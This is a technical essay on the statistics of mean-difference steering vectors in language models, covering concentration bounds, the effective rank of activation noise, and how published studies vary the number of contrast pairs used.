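*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) derives the bound as follows. The error has the same distribution as a vector of independent standard normal variables, each multiplied by its √(λᵢ/n). Moving the unscaled vector by a distance of 1 therefore changes the length of the error by at most √(λ₁/n). Gaussian concentration then implies that the length exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−nt²/(2λ₁)). Setting this probability equal to p and solving for t gives the second term of the bound. The first term is the root of the mean squared length, which the mean length can't exceed.

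Taking out the common factor shows the role of the effective rank:

√(trace(Σ_D)/n) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/p)/r)).

At p = 0.05, the allowance for unlucky samples adds 4 per cent to the distance when the effective rank r is 4,096, 24 per cent when it is 100, and 173 per cent when it is 2. To guarantee that the distance is at most 1 for 95 per cent of samples, the bound requires 108 pairs under the even spectrum and 746 under the spiked one.

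The second number is too high. Calculated from the distribution itself, the requirement is about 242 pairs for the spiked spectrum and about 104 for the even one. The bound is loose at low effective rank because it adds the full average error to a full allowance for the dominant direction, which already contributes half of that average. Even by the exact figures, a researcher who wants a 95 per cent guarantee instead of a good average needs well over twice as many pairs under spiked noise, compared with about 4 per cent more under even noise.

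Pair differences may not be Gaussian. The bound extends, with different constants, to *sub-Gaussian* noise, whose probability of extreme values falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian's in every direction. If we know only that the covariance exists, Lugosi and Mendelson give a weaker bound for the plain average, √(trace(Σ_D)/(np)). This is 4.5 times the root-mean-square error at p = 0.05 and 32 times at p = 0.001.

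A constructed case shows how an even covariance can mislead. Suppose ordinary pairs have even noise with a trace of 50, but one pair in a thousand, perhaps because of a formatting error, deviates by a further 224 in a random direction. These rare pairs add another 50 to the trace, and the covariance stays even, with a total trace of 100. The expected squared error for 100 pairs is still 1, and the Gaussian bound at p = 0.05 would be 1.04. Yet about one in ten sets of 100 pairs contains at least one bad pair, and the error in such a set has a length of 2.3 or more. In the other sets, the length is about 0.7.

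Lugosi and Mendelson call the sample mean "a risky choice" when such heavy tails are a concern. They construct an estimator that divides the sample into blocks, averages each block and combines the averages through a new kind of median. It satisfies a bound of the same form as the Gaussian one for every distribution with a finite covariance. The theorem is of little use for a few hundred pairs, because its constant in front of √(trace(Σ_D)/n) is 800 and, at p = 0.05, it requires 1,328 blocks, more than the number of pairs in most steering datasets. Lugosi and Mendelson chose these constants to keep the proof clear and expect that better ones exist.

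### Where the error points, and agreement by chance

Error along the i-th eigenvector makes up λᵢ/trace(Σ_D) of the average squared error. In the even spectrum, this share is 1/4,096 for every direction. In the spiked spectrum, half of the average squared error lies along one line, and this holds for every set of pairs from the same population.

Two independent estimates can therefore resemble each other through their errors alone. If ē and ē′ are the errors of two vectors, each estimated from its own n pairs, their inner product averages to zero, but its mean square is (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)/n². Dividing by the square of trace(Σ_D)/n gives 1/PR, so the typical cosine between two pure-noise vectors is about 1/√PR if their lengths don't vary much. For the even spectrum this is 1/64, the same as for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. For the spiked spectrum it is 0.5, but the lengths do vary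 there, and the exact root-mean-square cosine is 0.34, which is still 22 times the value for even noise.

Suppose a layer does not represent a concept, so that δ = 0, and a researcher computes vectors from two separate sets of pairs. Under spiked noise, the cosine between them exceeds 0.5 in absolute value about 17 per cent of the time, and about half of those cases are positive. Under even noise, this almost never happens. A researcher who applied the formula for comparing two estimates, 1/(1 + ν/n), to a cosine of 0.5 would infer an alignment of 0.71 with the true direction, even though there is no true direction. Using more pairs does not make a large cosine less likely, because it shrinks both errors without changing the distribution of the angle between them.

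The comparison is unreliable even when the signal is real. Suppose δ has length 2 and is perpendicular to the dominant direction, each set has 100 pairs, and both errors happen to lie two standard deviations out along that direction. Each estimate then has an alignment of 0.78 with δ. The cosine between the two estimates is 0.92 if the errors have the same sign and 0.31 if they have opposite signs, whereas the formula predicts 0.80.

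The data provide a better reference than 1/64. One can randomly choose which member of each pair counts as showing the concept, recompute both vectors, and record their cosine. Repeating this many times shows how often the actual noise produces a given cosine when the labels carry no information. The test is slightly strict because the relabelled differences still contain δ with random signs.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar objection to published claims that language models all give the same answers. Those claims rested on treating a cosine of 0.8 between two embedded answers as convergence and comparing it with the median of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. But among answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs also exceeded 0.8. The shared prompt raised these cosines, rather than sampling noise, but a comparison with unrelated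 directions was too easy to pass for much the same reason.

### Why covariances and principal components are different

The effective rank has a more direct effect on sample size when the target is Σ_D itself. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, study the largest error that a sample covariance matrix makes about the variance in any direction. For Gaussian data with mean zero, they show that this error, divided by λ₁, is on average of the order of

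the larger of √(r/n) and r/n.

The bound holds from above and below, up to constant factors, and does not contain d. With 100 pairs, the expression is about 0.14 for the spiked spectrum and 41 for the even one. These pairs estimate δ equally well under both spectra, but they give a usable covariance matrix only under the spiked one. For covariance estimation, a low effective rank saves samples at any level of total noise, because the theorem bounds the error relative to λ₁.

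A *principal component* is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and estimating it also requires a gap between eigenvalues. For the top eigenvector, let g be the distance from λ₁ to the next eigenvalue. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2016), in *New asymptotic results in principal component analysis*, report that the average squared cosine between the estimated and the true eigenvector falls short of 1 by at most a constant times

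(λ₁/g)² × r/n,

as long as r is not much larger than n. In the spiked spectrum g is almost equal to λ₁, so the expression is about 0.02. In the even spectrum there is no gap, and no top direction to find.

Measuring the effective rank runs into the same limit. With 100 pairs, all three counts come out at 99 or below, even when the true value is 4,096, because the sample covariance matrix has at most 99 nonzero eigenvalues. The participation ratio can be estimated without this limit. If D₁, D₂, D₃ and D₄ are four different pair differences, the squared inner product of D₁ − D₂ with D₃ − D₄ averages to exactly four times the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix. Averaging it over many groups of four and dividing by four estimates that sum without computing any eigenvalues, and the corrected trace gives the rest of the formula.

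## How uneven is activation noise in real language models?

The even and spiked spectra compared so far are hypothetical and were chosen to have the same trace. Published measurements range widely between them. In some layers the effective rank is close to 1, while in others hundreds of directions share the variance. Models differ, but much of the range comes from which activations researchers included in the covariance matrix, and few researchers used pair differences.

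### Spectra of ordinary text

Most measurements pool many tokens from running text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the share of variance along the first principal component at every layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers and d = 768. It estimates the covariance from 65,705 activations in 88 articles. The effective rank is the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, so it equals 1 divided by the first component's share of variance.

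| Pythia-160M activations | Share of first component | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 20 |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 10 |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.8 |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 1.7 |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 1.07 |
| Layer 7 | 90.8% | 1.10 |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 2.2 |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 1.6 |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 17 |

At layer 4 the participation ratio is about 1.15. Nearly all of this unevenness comes from a single direction. Removing that direction leaves variance with an effective rank of about 9.

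In randomly initialised copies of the model, the share stayed between 3.7 and 5.0 per cent at every layer, so training creates the dominant direction. These shares are still far above the 0.13 per cent that perfectly even noise would give in 768 dimensions, probably because some words are very common. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of the tokens and every token has its own random vector, the direction of "the" holds about 5 per cent of the variance. A contrast pair read at a fixed position, such as the final answer letter, has no noise of this kind.

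Models of the same size can differ a great deal in how uneven their activations are, even when they perform about equally well. Oskin trained 12-layer models with d = 768 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In the five runs that converged, the participation ratio fell to roughly ten in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. Training every layer to point towards the model's output directions cut the effective dimensions of the earlier layers from about 25 to 14, while perplexity and scores on two language benchmarks stayed within their usual range.

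*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found a similar split among larger models. In some, one or two principal components explain 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers, whereas others need hundreds of components at every depth. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the variance of single coordinates, using 2,048 tokens from instruction prompts. The coordinate with the largest variance accounted for about 9 per cent of the total on average, ranging from 1 to 17 per cent across models. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the variance of any coordinate, so when that share is 9 per cent, the effective rank is at most about 11.

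### What a few enormous activations do to a trace

The models that need only one or two components are those with extreme values in their middle layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found single coordinates near 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with maxima of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A coordinate of 8,000 adds 64 million to the squared length of an activation, while a coordinate of 40 adds 1,600.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes such *massive activations* as a handful of coordinates, hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, that occur at a single token position and hardly change from one input to the next. Suppose one token in 1,000 has an activation 100 times as long as the typical deviation of the others. It contributes about 0.001 × 100² = 10 times as much to the pooled variance as all the other tokens together. It therefore accounts for 91 per cent of the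 trace, and the effective rank is about 1.1, even if the other 999 tokens vary equally in every direction.

A massive activation inflates the trace only if the covariance pools activations from different token positions. At any one position it is nearly constant, so it adds to the mean but adds little to the variance. If it occurs at the first token and both inputs in a contrast pair start with the same token, it cancels exactly in their difference, because a language model computes the first token's activation without using later tokens.

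If the first tokens differ, the cancellation is only approximate. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) examined Qwen3-4B, which has no dedicated start token, and found that the massive activation keeps nearly the same direction across inputs. At this size, even a small difference in direction can matter. Two vectors 100 times the typical length, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, still differ by 4.5 times the typical length. Researchers who average over all tokens of an input would therefore benefit from leaving out the first one.

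*Outlier dimensions* in the last layer are a separate phenomenon. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) defines them as coordinates with extreme values for most inputs, and traces them to the model's tendency to predict frequent words. Leaving out one token does not remove them. Their constant part is again included in the mean, but the part that varies between tokens stays in the covariance.

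A model's scale doesn't determine whether it has outliers or how large they are. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser, that lacks the usual outliers.

### Where the dominant directions lie

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found that the main directions of variance were nearly perpendicular to the direction that favours the model's predicted next token. This held in all 18 models, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters. It is therefore plausible that a large error in a concept vector can have little immediate effect on the next token. However, Guda computed the variance across prompts, so the result doesn't show which directions the noise in a pair difference lies along. Guda also reports that, on prompts with one-word answers, the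 region nearest the prediction has fewer than 20 effective dimensions. That number is partly due to the method, which limits each of the two subspaces making up most of the region to between 2 and 12 dimensions.

The reason training favours a few directions is less settled. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that word frequency and the geometry of syntax both contribute. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less between training checkpoints than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the average position. In EuroBERT, which learns by filling in masked words, the relation was weak or absent on average. They also found that training gradients concentrate in the directions that dominate the activations. This supports their account of how the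 unevenness arises but doesn't measure its size.

Papers in this literature often use *anisotropy* to mean that activations all point roughly the same way, so that even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. This is a property of the mean activation, not of the noise around it. Schaeffer and colleagues noted the difference for their text embeddings, where the shared mean dominated the spectrum until they subtracted it. The part of the mean that both classes share cancels in δ̂, so a high average cosine similarity is not evidence that the pairs are noisy.

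### Three covariances

A concept dataset has at least three covariance matrices. Pooling all its activations gives one, the examples within a single class give another, and the differences within pairs give Σ_D. With equally large classes, the pooled matrix is

Σ_pool = (Σ₊ + Σ₋)/2 + δδᵀ/4.

The last term arises because each class mean lies a distance ‖δ‖/2 from the overall mean. The pooled matrix therefore includes the signal as well as the noise, so a strong concept makes the noise look more uneven.

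In the earlier example, each class has a trace of 250, of which 200 comes from a topic that partners share, and δ has length 2. The pooled trace is 251, while the trace of Σ_D is only 100. The effective ranks can differ even more. If the topic varies along one direction and the remaining 50 spreads evenly over 100 others, the effective rank is 250/200 = 1.25 within a class but 100 in the pair differences, where the topic cancels.

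Only Σ_D determines the error of a paired estimate. Most published spectra are computed from the covariance of all tokens in a corpus, which does not affect this error.

### Pair differences in the conceptor study

In an October 2026 study, Razdan and Balamurugan compared the spectrum within a class with the spectrum of pair differences. They used three chat models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and seven targets, including sycophancy, hallucination and humour. For each target, they combined five pairs of opposing instructions with 20 questions to get 100 contrast pairs. Each activation is an average over up to 50 tokens of the model's reply.

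They used a *conceptor*, a soft filter that replaces each covariance eigenvalue λ with λ/(λ + α⁻²), where the researcher chooses the *aperture* α. They fitted one conceptor to the activations that show the target and another to the pair differences, at layers 26, 26 and 30 of the three models. In all 21 combinations of model and target, the conceptor for pair differences had the higher entropy-based rank. It also needed more directions to reach 90 per cent of its trace.

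This is good evidence that, for such pairs, the spectrum of one class is a poor substitute for that of Σ_D and probably makes the noise look too concentrated. A shared question that cancels within each pair could produce this pattern. But a conceptor's rank depends on the size of the noise as well as its shape. With α = 0.05, the conceptor maps eigenvalues of 400 and 40 to 0.50 and 0.09, a ratio of 5.5. Doubling both eigenvalues leaves the ratio between them at 10 but lowers the conceptor's ratio to 4, so the filter looks more even. If partners share little, pair differences have about twice the variance of one class, and the rank rises even though the shape of the noise hasn't changed.

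Razdan and Balamurugan list the largest conceptor eigenvalue of every target at α = 0.05 for the layers where they intervened (9, 9 and 10). These eigenvalues are at most 0.17, small enough for the distortion to be mild. The distortion may be worse in later layers because activations tend to grow with depth, as Figliolia and Millidge (2026) explain in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*. Doubling the length of all activations quadruples every eigenvalue of their covariance. Comparing raw traces between layers or models therefore means little unless each trace is divided by the squared length of δ.

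Solving for λ from the listed values also gives a rough estimate of the largest within-class variance, which is 8.5 to 82 in the smaller Qwen model, depending on the target, and 0.4 to 0.8 in Llama. A variance of 82 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9. The base version of that Qwen model has single coordinates near 8,000, so these very large values evidently contribute little to the variation in averages over generated tokens.

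The ranking may not carry over to multiple-choice pairs. In those pairs, the answer letter has four times as much variance in the pair differences as within a class, so if it is the dominant direction, Σ_D could well be the more uneven matrix. The 100 pairs are also not independent, since 20 of them share each pair of instructions. The comparison includes neither the trace of Σ_D nor the length of δ, so we can't use it to calculate how many pairs are needed.

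### What a small sample can measure

The trace is easy to estimate. The sum of the coordinates' sample variances, computed with n − 1 in the denominator, equals trace(Σ_D) on average for any n of at least 2. For Gaussian noise, the relative standard deviation of this estimate is √(2/(PR × (n − 1))), where PR is the participation ratio. With 50 pairs, that is 10 per cent if PR is 4 and 2 per cent if PR is 100.

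Effective rank is much harder, and the bias begins well before the count reaches its ceiling of n − 1. For Gaussian noise, the uncorrected participation ratio of a sample follows roughly

1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/PR + 1/(n − 1).

The extra term appears because the sum of squared eigenvalues includes the product of each pair's deviation with itself, and that product is large regardless of the spectrum.

| True participation ratio | Typical value from 100 pairs | Typical value from 1,000 pairs |
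|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 500 |
| 4,096 | 97 | 803 |

A hundred pairs are enough to detect very concentrated noise, but hardly enough to distinguish 1,000 noisy directions from 4,096 without the correction based on groups of four pairs. The ratio of trace to largest eigenvalue is also underestimated. For perfectly even noise in 4,096 dimensions, 100 pairs would give a ratio of about 75 instead of 4,096. In the conceptor study, both matrices come from 100 rows, so the ratio has the same ceiling for both. This probably shrinks the gap between their ratios, since the ratio for the flatter spectrum is underestimated more.

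The same bias affects a better-known figure. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, roughly 500 to 800 principal components explain 80 per cent of the variance in what each of layers 4 to 20 adds to the residual stream. With unlimited samples, perfectly even noise would need 80 per cent of the components, or 3,277. But the paper used 4,096 tokens of WikiText, as many samples as dimensions, and random-matrix theory predicts that even noise would then appear to need only about 1,580. The contributions are still uneven, but less so than a comparison with 3,277 suggests.

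They also measured cosines between the contributions of adjacent layers on different tokens, which avoids using the sample covariance. These cosines had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 1/64 for random directions. If adjacent layers shared the same noisy directions, this would correspond to a participation ratio of about 940. Both figures describe single-layer contributions. The residual stream is the sum of the contributions from all layers, and its noise may be more even or less even.

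The formula for effective rank can matter as much as the sample size. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) computes an entropy-based effective rank from the singular values of the activations within single long prompts. Singular values are proportional to standard deviations, not variances, so low-variance directions get far more weight. For the spiked spectrum used earlier, the entropy-based effective rank is 128 when computed from variances and about 3,900 when computed from singular values.

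### The missing pair of numbers

No published work appears to report both trace(Σ_D) and the length of δ for any standard concept dataset, although an appendix or code release may contain them. The spectra described here can't replace those measurements, because ν depends on the total noise relative to the signal, not on how the noise is distributed.

Anyone who has saved the activations of a set of contrast pairs can compute both numbers in a few lines of code, including the correction for the excess length of δ̂. Until researchers report these numbers, readers can estimate ν only indirectly, from how quickly a vector stabilizes as researchers add pairs.

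## What happened when researchers varied the number of pairs?

If the noise-to-signal ratio ν is small, a vector computed from a few dozen pairs should point in almost the same direction as one computed from several hundred. Few researchers have tested this directly. Researchers more often vary the number of pairs and measure how well the vector steers the model or how much it damages the model's other abilities. These measures may level off at a different number of pairs than the direction does.

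### How quickly the direction settles

Braun ran the most detailed test of the direction itself, on Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13. He used 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude, and computed a reference vector for each dataset from 500 pairs. He then drew 25 random subsets at each size from 15 to 150 pairs, in steps of 15, and recorded the average cosine between the subset vectors and the reference. Most datasets passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concludes that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector in most datasets, and he uses 250 in his other experiments to be safe.

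The subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so the cosines overstate the alignment with δ and need to be corrected before they can be used to estimate ν.

The datasets converged at clearly different speeds. To examine the early part of the curves, Braun repeated the experiment with 10 to 100 pairs in steps of ten and found that the easier a dataset was to steer, the faster its vector tended to converge. He had expected this from a measure he calls *directional agreement*, the average cosine between each of 250 single-pair differences and their mean vector. In the six most steerable datasets, the single-pair differences mostly pointed the same way as the mean vector. In the six least steerable, they were scattered, some nearly perpendicular to it. Across all 36 datasets, those with higher agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer test prompts on which steering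 pushed the model the wrong way.

Directional agreement is close to being the noise-to-signal ratio in another form. By the same approximation as before, the cosine between one pair difference and the average of n of them is about

√((1 + ν/n) / (1 + ν)).

With 250 pairs, this gives an agreement of 0.50 if ν is 3, 0.21 if ν is 25 and 0.12 if ν is 100. Pure noise still gives 0.06, because each difference is included in the average it is compared with. High agreement means a small ν, and a vector with a small ν converges with fewer pairs, so it follows from arithmetic that datasets with higher agreement converge faster. Braun's real finding is the link between agreement and steering, which the arithmetic does not guarantee.

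The length of δ may explain part of the link. Braun adds the vector without rescaling it, so a longer δ both steers more strongly and lowers ν. The pair differences were longer, on average, in the more steerable datasets. The share of prompts shifted in the wrong direction is better evidence, because lengthening a vector mostly changes the size of each shift rather than its sign.

Braun also divided the length of each pair difference by the length of the vector, and this ratio was closer to 1 in the more steerable datasets. With 500 pairs, the ratio should be roughly √(1 + ν), or about 5 if ν is 25, so it depends on the same quantity as directional agreement. It is just as easy to compute from saved activations.

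*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same datasets, makes a stronger claim about stability. It compares vectors built from seven kinds of prompt. With 5 to 30 random samples, vectors from the same kind of prompt varied so much that the variation hid the differences between kinds. With 200 to 500 samples, vectors computed from different random draws had a cosine similarity above 0.99.

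That figure is hard to reconcile with the thresholds in the thesis. A dataset that only just reaches 0.95 with 150 pairs would not reach 0.99 between redrawn sets of 200, so the claim must apply to the less noisy datasets or the upper end of the range. Overlap also raises the cosine, because each dataset has 1,000 samples and two random sets of 500 share at least half their pairs on average. The remark about 5 to 30 samples is better supported, because small sets hardly overlap and the remark is consistent with the formula. At ν = 25, the formula gives a cosine of only about 0.29 between vectors from two separate sets of ten pairs.

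### From one sample to 800: multiple-choice behaviour and MMLU

Hao and colleagues steered the Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B with vectors from the same family of two-choice questions that Braun used. They measured how much steering changed the share of test questions on which the model chose the answer that shows the target behaviour. Vectors from 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the training data gave almost identical results across layers and across steering strengths from −10 to 10.

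Twenty per cent of the data is 160 samples, so this comparison begins about where Braun's sweep ends. The alignment formula predicts little change in that range. At ν = 25, it predicts that going from 160 to 800 pairs raises the cosine from 0.93 to 0.98. The flat curves are therefore expected, but the comparison doesn't cover smaller samples.

Hao and colleagues tried sample sizes from the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) to find where the benefit of more data tails off. They report diminishing returns at around 80 samples in the abstract and convergence at around 100 in the body of the paper. The sweep is too coarse to tell the two numbers apart, since the nearest sizes in the sequence are 55, 89 and 144. The curves are also averages over all behaviours. The largest change from steering varied between behaviours with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so the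 average could easily hide a behaviour that needs several hundred samples.

The researchers measured side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, at a steering strength of +2. The table shows the average percentage change relative to the unsteered model.

| Samples | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7 | −60.0 |
| 2 | −8.9 | −31.6 |
| 3 | −4.8 | −17.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | −9.0 |
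| 8 | 3.3 | −12.4 |
| 13 | 3.6 | −9.3 |
| 21 | 2.1 | −13.8 |
| 34 | 3.4 | −8.4 |
| 55 | 3.2 | −7.4 |
| 89 | 3.7 | −8.4 |

The sign convention is unclear. Hao and colleagues label these numbers "degradation", which would make −60.0 an enormous improvement, but they also write that more samples lead to less degradation, so a negative number must mean a loss. A positive number probably means a gain, because they name 89 samples as the best size for the 8B model, and 3.7 is the best value in its column only if positive numbers are gains. On that reading, steering the 8B model with five or more samples improved its score by 2 to 4 per cent, a surprising result that they don't discuss.

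The 70B column is easier to interpret. A vector from a single sample lowered the model's score by 60 per cent, and most of that loss was gone at five samples. With more samples, the change in score varies between −7.4 and −13.8 with no steady trend. The table has no error bars, and the MMLU development split that Hao and colleagues used has only 285 questions, so differences of a few points between neighbouring sizes may well be due to chance. The table is good evidence that one to three samples are too few at this strength, but weak evidence that 89 are better than five.

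The table also seems to conflict with another of their conclusions, that larger models are more resistant to damage from steering. They based that conclusion on how coherent the models' answers to new questions remained. On MMLU, the 70B model did worse than the 8B model at every sample size, even though the steering strength of +2 was well inside the range in which steering worked for the 70B model.

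Those new questions also tested whether the vectors work outside the data they came from. The set has 540 questions on nine behaviours, half offering a choice between two options and half open-ended. Llama 3 70B rated the steered answers for behaviour and coherence. Steering had no obvious effect on the behaviour apart from a faint upward trend at strengths between −2 and 2, and strong steering mainly made the text incoherent. More pairs from the original multiple-choice questions would probably not have helped, since they only bring the estimate closer to the δ of those questions.

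Hao and colleagues also tried vectors built from a single pair of high-level instructions, such as one to maximise control over decisions and one to defer to humans. These vectors did badly on the multiple-choice test, but they differed from the others in format as well as in the number of pairs, so the failure can't be attributed to the number alone.

### Open-ended writing

Mean-difference vectors can change open-ended text when the pairs consist of open-ended responses. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including the mean difference (which they call DiffMean), prompting and fine-tuning, on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of 500 concepts, a language model wrote 72 pairs of responses to the same instructions, with the concept present in one response in each pair and absent from the other. To see how much data each method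 needs, they repeated the steering for 50 of the concepts with 3, 6, 18, 36 and 72 pairs (6 to 144 labelled responses).

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate each steered response from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. Their score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, and it is zero if any of them is zero. A vector can therefore lose points by failing to express the concept or by making the responses less relevant or less fluent.

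On the 9B model, DiffMean kept a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples. Several trained methods, including LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, needed more data to approach their full effect. However, DiffMean's full effect is small, so it could only fall by a small amount.

Using only a few pairs failed on the 2B model. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues gave each method 24 labelled responses, or 12 pairs, and repeated this with five random draws. The next table compares the average gain over the unsteered model with the gain from all 72 pairs, which comes from a different part of their study.

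| Method | 2B, 12 pairs | 2B, 72 pairs | 9B, 12 pairs | 9B, 72 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| DiffMean with shuffled labels | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Prompting | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With 12 pairs, DiffMean achieved about 60 per cent of its full gain on the 9B model but only about 12 per cent on the 2B model, where it was barely better than a vector built from randomly labelled responses.

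The comparison is rough because the test prompts and some of the concepts differ between the two parts of the study. The last two rows, which show prompting and a method that takes a ready-made direction from a sparse autoencoder (a dictionary of directions trained separately on the model's activations), give an idea of how much this matters. Neither method uses the labelled responses, so each should have the same gain in both columns for a given model if the tests are equally hard. Prompting's gains are nearly the same, but the autoencoder's gain on the 2B model is lower in the 12-pair column, which suggests that this test was harder for weak methods. That probably explains some of DiffMean's drop from 0.22 to 0.03, but hardly all of it.

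Yang and colleagues also report the standard deviation of the gain across the five draws. For DiffMean on the 2B model, it was 0.039 for a typical concept and 0.034 with shuffled labels. The vectors had so little effect that differences between them hardly showed in the score, so the low standard deviation does not mean that 12 pairs gave a stable vector.

Both experiments used the steering strength that worked best with all the data, but a smaller sample may need a different strength. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, varied sample size and steering strength together in Llama 3.1 8B. Their standard vector uses 200 examples, made by combining each of 20 questions with five prompts that encourage a behaviour and five that discourage it. GPT-4.1 rated the steered responses for the behaviour, coherence and relevance. Vectors from small datasets worked best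 at low strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the strength increased and didn't make the text incoherent until higher strengths. The curve they show is for a single persona, a vegan.

The researchers conclude that 10 pairs are enough to capture the direction, while 100 or more reduce the noise, which permits stronger steering. The claim about strength follows from their measurements, but the claim about direction is an inference, because they did not compare the vectors with each other. If ν is 25, a vector from 10 pairs has an alignment of only 0.53 with δ, yet it might still make the model write like a vegan.

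Bas and Novak also noticed that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the dataset grew, even though steering improved. This is expected, because noise makes δ̂ longer than δ, and the excess shrinks as n grows. At ν = 25, a vector from ten pairs is typically about 1.9 times as long as δ, and one from 100 pairs about 1.1 times. A small-sample vector therefore adds more noise at the same multiplier, which by itself would make the text collapse at a lower multiplier. Yang and colleagues may have steered too strongly with their smallest samples for the same reason. If so, a lower strength would have given better results with those samples.

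### Reasoning models and personas

Two papers from October 2026 found that sample size had almost no effect on behaviour. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studies reasoning models that often fail to finish their answers after pruning, the removal of a large share of a model's weights. It steers them with a direction built from two classes of samples. Without steering, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and pruned by 60 per cent finished 34.2 per cent of its programming answers. With steering, it finished between 52.9 and 57.6 per cent, whether the direction was built from 50 samples per class, 100 per class or the full set. Steering also worked about equally well at all three sizes on a second model, OpenThinker3-7B. The result supports the common practice of using 50 to 100 examples, but it doesn't show whether ten would be enough, because 50 was the smallest size tested.

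*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) steered a model on a set of mathematics problems using 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 350 samples, and found little change in how strongly the persona came through or how stable the content was. Stability is the average content score divided by its standard deviation, so it describes the model's answers, not the direction. Instead of taking a mean difference, the method trains a linear classifier to detect the persona, removes the classifier's direction from the activations, and repeats this several times to collect a set of directions. The formula trace(Σ_D)/n does not apply to these directions, so the results are only indirect evidence about averages.

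### The numbers researchers use

Most papers that use mean differences treat the number of examples as a fixed setting. For refusal vectors, several papers follow a 2024 method by Arditi and colleagues, which subtracts a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses 128 requests of each kind and calls this number "standard for steering vectors, which are data-efficient". *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also uses 128 of each. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) cites the same method for its 200 contrastive examples, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) cites it for 450 requests of each kind.

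The harmful requests come from collections such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so they are not contrast pairs with a shared question whose effect cancels when activations are subtracted. Variation in both samples therefore adds to the error, and 128 requests of each kind may give an estimate only as precise as one from far fewer than 128 contrast pairs.

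A large sample can also contain few examples of one class. *ALTSTEER* (2026) samples 2,500 examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and builds its refusal vector by splitting the harmful prompts into those the model refuses and those it answers, so the class sizes depend on the model. If the model refused 90 per cent of 2,500 prompts and the noise were equal in both classes, the vector would be no more accurate than one built from 450 prompts of each kind.

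For persona vectors, the number of responses can be misleading for another reason. The usual recipe comes from a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues. As *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes it, a language model writes five pairs of opposing instructions and 40 questions, 20 of which are used to extract the vector. The model under study then gives ten responses to each combination of instruction and question, and a judge discards responses that don't fit the instruction. This yields at most 1,000 responses on each side. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses similar numbers, with 20 base prompts, five ways of inducing the persona and ten responses to each combination. It keeps only responses that score above 50 for both coherence and persona strength.

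A thousand responses of this kind are not a thousand independent pairs, because they share five instructions and 20 questions. Suppose that, in the difference between two opposing responses, 10 per cent of the noise depends on the instructions, 30 per cent on the question and 60 per cent on the single response. The expected squared error is then

trace(Σ_D) × (0.10/5 + 0.30/20 + 0.60/1,000),

which equals the error of 28 independent pairs. Sampling 100 responses per combination instead of ten would hardly change this. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* itself uses a reduced version of the recipe, with five instruction pairs, 12 questions and one response each. Under the same assumptions, its 60 pairs are worth 18 independent ones. It would then have almost two thirds of the value of the full recipe for 6 per cent of the responses. The percentages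 are invented, but they show why a researcher with time to spare should write more questions and instructions before sampling more responses.

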